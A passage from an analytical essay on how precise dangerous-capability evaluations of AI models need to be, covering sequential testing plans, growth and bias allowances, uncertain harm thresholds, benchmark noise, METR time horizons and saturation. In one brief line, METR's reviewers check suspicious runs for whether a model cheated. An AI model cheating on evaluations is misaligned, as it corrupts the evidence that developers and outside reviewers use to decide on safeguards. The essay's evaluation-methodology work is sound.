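The best questions to use depend on the purpose of the test. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) picks questions close to the model's estimated ability, which makes sense for ranking models. For a threshold decision, the tester only needs to know whether the model is above the threshold. Some researchers on mastery testing therefore choose the questions that are most informative at the threshold, especially when they use Wald's test. Bartroff and colleagues mention simulations in which a third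 method, which chooses questions by how well they separate two ability levels, sometimes did better than either.

This approach requires the tester to first estimate every task's difficulty from the results of many models, and different tasks may be hard for a new model. A score of 50% on the selected tasks also doesn't imply 50% on the full set, so the developer has to convert the threshold to the ability scale. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, recalibrates the difficulties for each version of its question bank, and ability estimates from different versions are not directly comparable. A threshold on that scale would have to be converted again after every revision.

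The most informative tasks are used most, so they are the most likely to leak into training data. Exam boards limit how often each question appears. When Bartroff and colleagues showed each question to at most a quarter of candidates and balanced the topics, the tests became longer and had less statistical power. A developer that rotated its best tasks to limit leaks should expect a similar loss.

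### Allowing for growth before the next evaluation

An evaluation measures a model on one date, but the safeguards have to be adequate until the next one. In the meantime the model may become more capable through better prompts, new tools, further training or a larger token budget. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to give warning of this kind of approach. A developer with a numerical threshold can subtract a growth allowance G, the gain it expects before the next evaluation, along with the allowance B for downward bias:

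action limit = T − G − B − z₁₋β × √(σ² + τ²).

Here τ (tau) is the uncertainty of the growth forecast, expressed as a standard deviation.

Suppose there is no bias, the expected gain is 3 points and τ is 1.5 points. With 330 tasks, the action limit is about 39.6%. Quadrupling the number of tasks raises it only to about 42.2%, because more tasks don't reduce the expected gain or the uncertainty about it. The developer could instead test twice as often. If gains in different periods are independent, two tests of 330 tasks allow an action limit of about 41.5%, compared with 41.2% for one test of 660. The difference is small, but testing more often would also give earlier warning of an unexpected leap.

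Growth in percentage points is hard to extrapolate because a score rises fastest in the middle of its range. Under the simplest item-response model, with equally difficult tasks, a gain in ability that lifts one model from 10% to 20% would lift another from 50% to 69%. A developer that estimates growth from early, low scores will therefore set the allowance too small just as its models approach the threshold.

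An ability scale avoids much of this problem. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) places models from successive half-years on a common scale. It drops every question that the three strongest models of the previous half-year all answered correctly, and uses the rest to estimate the ability of both the old and the new models. The difference between generations estimates growth per half-year, which a tester can convert to points near the threshold. This covers growth between models, but to estimate how much a single model improves after its release, the developer would have to retest an older model with the latest tools.

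### A schedule for three models

Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the developer allows 2 points for downward bias and 3 for growth, enough to cover an unusually large gain. A model whose results centre on 45% could have a true score of 47% and reach 50% before the next evaluation, so the developer must avoid clearing models whose results centre on 45% or more. If the smallest difference worth detecting is 5 points below that line, the developer also wants to clear most models whose results centre on 40% or less.

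The developer looks at the results up to three times and divides the 1% tolerance for misses among the looks.

| Tasks so far | Clear the model | Continue testing | Apply safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 or fewer solved | 31 to 51 | 52 or more |
| 400 | 152 or fewer | 153 to 183 | 184 or more |
| 1,600 | 668 or fewer | – | 669 or more |

If the tasks are independent, this plan misses a model at the 45% line at most 0.9% of the time. It raises a false alarm for a model at 40% at most 9.2% of the time.

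The first model solves 22 of 100 tasks, and the developer clears it at once. The standard error is about 4 points, which is small enough this far from the threshold but would be far too large close to it.

The second model solves 36 of the first 100 tasks, so testing continues. After 400 tasks it has solved 148, or 37%, with a standard error of 2.4 points, and the developer clears it. This score is 15 points higher than the first model's, and another gain half that size would bring the next model to the threshold. The developer should start preparing the safeguards now and decide whether it is willing to write the 1,200 extra tasks that a third round of testing would need.

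The third model solves 44 of the first 100 tasks and 178 of the first 400, or 44.5%. The developer should stop testing at this point and apply the safeguards, even though testing should continue according to the table. To be cleared, the model would have to solve no more than 490 of the remaining 1,200 tasks, and the chance of that is about 10%, given its results so far and a flat prior. Running those tasks would cost $360,000 at $300 each, while a 10% chance of avoiding a $2.5 million false alarm is worth $250,000. Stopping early to apply the safeguards can cause a false alarm, but it can't cause a missed crossing.

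The developer may later want to retest the third model to try to remove the safeguards. Each attempt gives a model on the 45% line up to another 1% chance of being wrongly cleared, so five attempts could bring the total to about 5%. The developer should therefore fix the number of retests in advance and divide the original 1% among them.

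## What can be required when the link from score to harm is weak?

The schedule for three models assumed that 50% was the right threshold. For many dangerous abilities, nobody knows which score corresponds to the harm the developer wants to prevent. In medicine, Sandberg and colleagues reserve outcome-based specifications (Model 1) for tests with a straightforward and strong link to decisions and outcomes. For other tests, laboratories base specifications on biological variation (Model 2) or the state of the art (Model 3).

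AI evaluations have two disadvantages compared with blood tests. Two good laboratories testing for glucose measure the same substance, but two tests of hacking skill may measure quite different abilities. Doctors can also follow patients for years and see who falls ill, whereas an AI developer has few cases to learn from because it is trying to prevent an outcome that may never have happened.

### Why cyber gets a number and biology does not

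Anterola and colleagues looked for numerical thresholds in both fields, using expected harm as the common measure. To estimate an attacker's chance of success, they needed a test that models had not mastered, that other organisations had validated and that closely resembled the real danger. For cyberattacks they chose TLO, the simulated network with 32 steps. They rejected Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, because the best models already scored about 93% on it.

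The paper identifies no such test for biology. It divides a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. Written tests mostly cover the stages where the obstacle is information, while the other stages depend on materials and hands-on skill. Analysts can compare estimates of cybercrime with breach reports, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check a forecast against outcomes. The paper therefore sets no numerical threshold for biology and describes the evidence that would justify one.

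The stages also make a high score harder to interpret. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a model raises the chance of good planning from 50% to 100% and changes nothing else. The overall chance doubles, but a later model cannot raise it further through better planning, even if it scores higher on a harder planning test. This argument is weaker if laboratory automation turns practical obstacles into informational ones, as Anterola and colleagues expect it may.

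Trials with human participants measure something closer to the harm itself, but they are small. In one series of trials, Anthropic's warning level was a ratio of 2, meaning that people with the model scored twice as high as people without it. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, both reported without confidence intervals. If each group's average had a standard error of 10% of its value, the ratio would have a standard error of about 14%, and the 95% interval around 1.97 would run from 1.5 to 2.6. The results would then be little evidence that the true ratio for Opus 4.5 was below 2, or that it was higher than for Opus 4.

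The cyber threshold does not fully meet the Milan condition either, because it marks a capability milestone and does not depend on the harm estimates. Even so, a weak link from score to harm can support a decision when the estimated harm is far from the reference level, which the paper sets at $1 billion a year. In the harm model's central estimate, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds about $68 billion of damage a year, and the added damage exceeds the reference level across the whole range of estimates for the current cost of cybercrime. For access limited to vetted users, whether the damage exceeds that level depends on which estimate is right, so the harm model cannot settle the decision.

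### A precise score and an uncertain threshold

Suppose experts believe that serious danger begins at a score of about 50%, but their uncertainty about that figure has a standard deviation of 8 points. This uncertainty enters the calculation in the same way as the uncertainty of a growth forecast. To keep the chance of clearing a dangerous model at 1%, the developer needs an action limit below 50% by

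2.33 × √(σ² + 8²),

where σ is the standard error of the score. The table gives this margin for tests of different sizes.

| Independent tasks | Standard error (points) | Margin if the threshold is known exactly | Margin if it is uncertain by 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 12 | 22 |
| 330 | 2.8 | 6 | 20 |
| 1,300 | 1.4 | 3 | 19 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 19 |

Going from 330 to 1,300 tasks would halve the margin if the threshold were known, but it narrows the margin by less than a point when the threshold is this uncertain. Under the rule of a half from Model 2, a reasonable place to stop is a standard error of 4 points, half the uncertainty of the threshold. That takes about 160 tasks and makes the total uncertainty only 12% larger than the threshold's alone. A developer with money left over would do better to spend it on finding out where the threshold should be, for example through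 a larger trial of how much the model helps people.

Real cyber estimates have the same problem. The top of the estimated range for the world's cybercrime losses is ten times the bottom, while the top of the range for Mythos Preview's success rate on TLO is only about three times the bottom. If harm were proportional to both, and the uncertainty in each followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, measuring the success rate with unlimited attempts would narrow the range of the harm estimate by only about 9% on that scale.

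More fundamentally, a guard band of 6 points does not correspond to a fixed difference in harm. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way degrees Celsius do. A gain of 5 points may be trivial in one part of the scale and decisive in another. Experts can still say that one model is more capable than another.

### Comparing noise with progress

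A laboratory that cannot link a test to outcomes can still compare the test's error with the natural variation in a healthy person. AI models have no equivalent, because a released model's weights stay the same from day to day and its ability does not fluctuate around a steady level. There is also no healthy population from which to calculate a reference interval.

The nearest substitute is the difference between successive models, since a developer has to notice when a new model is more capable than the last one it assessed. The formula for the smallest reliable change in HbA1c still works without its within-person term. At 95% confidence, two scores with the same standard error must differ by

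√2 × 1.96 × σ, or about 2.8σ.

Anterola and colleagues give approximate scores of 35%, 38% and 42% for Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the virology test with images. To distinguish a 3-point gain from noise, a tester needs a standard error of at most 1.1 points on each score, which takes about 2,000 independent questions. Even then, the tester would miss a true 3-point gain half the time.

Comparing both models on the same questions lets a tester detect smaller differences, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. For two models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives 11 points as the smallest reliable difference if the tester treats their results as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

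These gains apply only to comparisons between models, so they suit a relative trigger, such as Anthropic's promise to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. They do not help measure how far a model is from a fixed threshold.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of noise relative to differences between models. It covers 30 benchmarks and several hundred open-weight models. It defines a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score, and its noise as the relative scatter in one model's score over the last few checkpoints (copies saved during training).

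They then tested whether a benchmark's ratio of signal to noise predicts how well it guides the choice of training data. Developers often train small models on several datasets and use the best dataset for a large model. The team trained small models on 25 datasets and counted how often the small models' scores put a pair of datasets in the same order as the scores of models with a billion parameters. The ratio accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the orders matched, while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly.

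A larger test was not always more precise. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios together separated models better than the full test did, and using only those subjects raised the share of correct rankings by 2.6 percentage points. Many of the noisiest subjects also had faulty questions.

Changing the measure made a larger difference. The team measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer instead of checking the model's own answer. On a mathematics test, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.9 to 88.6 and the share of correct rankings from 51% to 90%.

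A developer should be careful about copying this for safeguards. The probability a model gives to a correct answer is less noisy than its success at a task, but it is a less direct measure of what an attacker could do with the model. Similarly, choosing questions by their signal-to-noise ratio favors those that best separate models, which may not be those that test dangerous abilities. Heineman and colleagues also studied mostly small models and only the noise from training, so their ratios cannot be used directly as limits for frontier models.

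*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range. The cutoff ignores the benchmark's measured noise, so a noisy benchmark can do well on this measure by chance. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, measures noise first, which is safer. Three repeats of each set-up gave an average standard deviation of 0.7 points, which makes 1.9 points the smallest reliable difference between two single runs. But the standard deviation ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another, so a tester cannot assume that a standard error measured on one model applies to another.

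When AI models grade the answers, the grading adds noise to the scores. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), differences between the tested systems accounted for only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance in scores on two well-known benchmarks. With 30 questions, one judge and one run, the smallest detectable difference was between 0.58 and 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Judges disagree about which systems are better, and averaging out that disagreement requires more judges rather than more questions.

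The AI version of Model 2 also lacks a natural limit on useful precision. In a laboratory, a patient's own variation sets that limit, but for a model with fixed weights, greater precision keeps revealing smaller differences, whether or not they matter. The developer has to decide how small a difference is worth detecting.

### Current practice as a standard

Under Model 3, evaluations would have to match the best current ones. METR's time horizons, which many people use to follow AI progress, show a risk of this standard. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR runs each task six times and fits a curve to the results.

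Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the interval covers more than 14 months of progress.

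Suppose a developer had to apply safeguards at a horizon of 24 hours. If the upper half of the interval followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Opus 4.6 would have about a 21% chance of already being past that threshold. To reduce that chance to 1%, the upper end of the interval would have to fall from 66 hours to about 21. Although the best available measurement would meet a Model 3 specification, it would still be far too imprecise for this decision.

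The interval also leaves out some errors. Human times for the longest tasks are often guesses. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in task lengths might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that random uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore more reliable for forecasting growth than for judging whether a model is above or below a fixed threshold.

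In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. This complicates growth forecasts, because going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

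There is much less evidence on noise from test infrastructure, the software and computers that run an evaluation. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models' horizons with new tasks and new infrastructure, and most results fell within the old intervals. This is weak reassurance because the intervals are so wide, and the effects of the new tasks and the new infrastructure cannot be separated. The repeats in *DecoyCount* do not cover differences in implementation either. Two teams could measure this noise directly by running the same model on the same tasks, each with its own set-up.

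Clinical laboratories do this routinely through external quality assessment, which is how they know the state of the art. AI developers mostly run their own versions of tests and report the results in their own ways. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard called STREAM.

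All three reports included a version of the virology test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it but left out the human experts' scores, while the other two companies gave the experts' scores without intervals. No report met the criteria for showing sample questions or for fully describing the elicitation. The companies wrote these reports before the standard existed. The reports were among the more detailed at the time, so typical reporting was probably worse. Without published intervals, nobody can work out what precision the industry achieves or require companies to achieve it.

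### Scores near the ceiling

A model that solves 98 of 100 tasks has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 5 points for a model that solves half. The narrower interval is misleading, because near the ceiling a large gain in ability produces only a small gain in score. In the simplest item-response model, with equally difficult tasks, the standard error of the ability estimate is

1 / √(n × s × (1 − s)),

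where n is the number of tasks and s is the score as a fraction. The unit is a step that multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

| Score on 100 tasks | Standard error of the score (points) | Standard error of ability (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 98% | 1.4 | 0.71 |

When a model's score rises from 50% to 98%, the standard error of the score shrinks by a factor of 3.6, but the standard error of its estimated ability grows by the same factor. If a model solves all 100 tasks, the exact 95% interval for its score is 96.4% to 100%, but the interval for its ability has no upper limit. If a framework required only a small standard error in the score, the requirement would be easiest to meet with tests that models had already mastered.

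The same effect explains much of the width of METR's interval. As Understanding AI reported in April, METR needs a model to fail some tasks to set an upper bound on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. In May, METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Repeating a saturated test does not help. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves that if a model improves only at difficulties where a benchmark has no tasks, the distribution of its results on that benchmark does not change. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a gradual version of this effect, in which easy tasks contribute less as the leading models improve.

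A test's format can also hide a real difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to choose one correct answer. When the test's creators asked both models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling at 59%, so a test can be saturated well below 100%.

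METR has responded with harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's capability measurements. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A score of zero creates the opposite problem, since the test cannot distinguish a model that is nearly good enough from one that is nowhere close.

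### Score triggers or overall judgement?

Given these weaknesses, a developer has good reason to look at all the evidence together instead of letting one score decide. A threshold's fixed wording can also be a poor guide to risk. Anterola and colleagues describe how Anthropic handled this problem with CB-2, its threshold for new biological weapons, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Taken literally, the wording about "significant help" already applied to many models. Anthropic did not think those models posed the risk it had in mind, so it set the literal reading aside and said it would probably revise the text.

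That may well have been the right decision, but it also illustrates the objection to relying on judgement. A company that finds a model past its threshold can conclude that the threshold was badly written, and outsiders then have to assess a long argument, much of it based on tests they cannot repeat. Anterola and colleagues warn that when commitments are hard to compare, developers can claim similar standards while releasing models under very different conditions, which puts pressure on the more careful ones.

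OpenAI and Anthropic handled two models from April 2026 differently. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, which brought deployment safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on TLO, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so no commitment in its policy took effect. This contrast is weaker evidence for score triggers than it seems, because OpenAI also relied on judgement when it applied the category. But OpenAI had fixed the consequences in advance, so outsiders could check whether it followed through.

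Scores also depend on judgement. METR's reviewers read suspicious runs and decide whether the model cheated, which can change its score. But METR can count these changes and apply the same rules to the next model.

Doctors routinely combine test results with judgement, which usually serves patients better than a rigid cutoff. But they see many patients and often learn whether they were right. A developer judging the risk of a catastrophe gets almost no such feedback, and if nothing happens, it cannot tell whether its judgement was good or lucky. A written record is therefore more important for AI than for medicine. One STREAM criterion is that developers state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined did so in concrete terms.

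A developer can also measure the error in a judgement. If experts rate a model separately before they discuss it, the spread of their ratings shows how much the conclusion depends on who was asked. The three chemists who assessed Mythos 5.1 disagreed widely. The developer would need more chemists to settle that disagreement. Giving the same three people more of the model's answers would not settle it, for the reason that *Ask Which, Not How Good* gives for AI judges.
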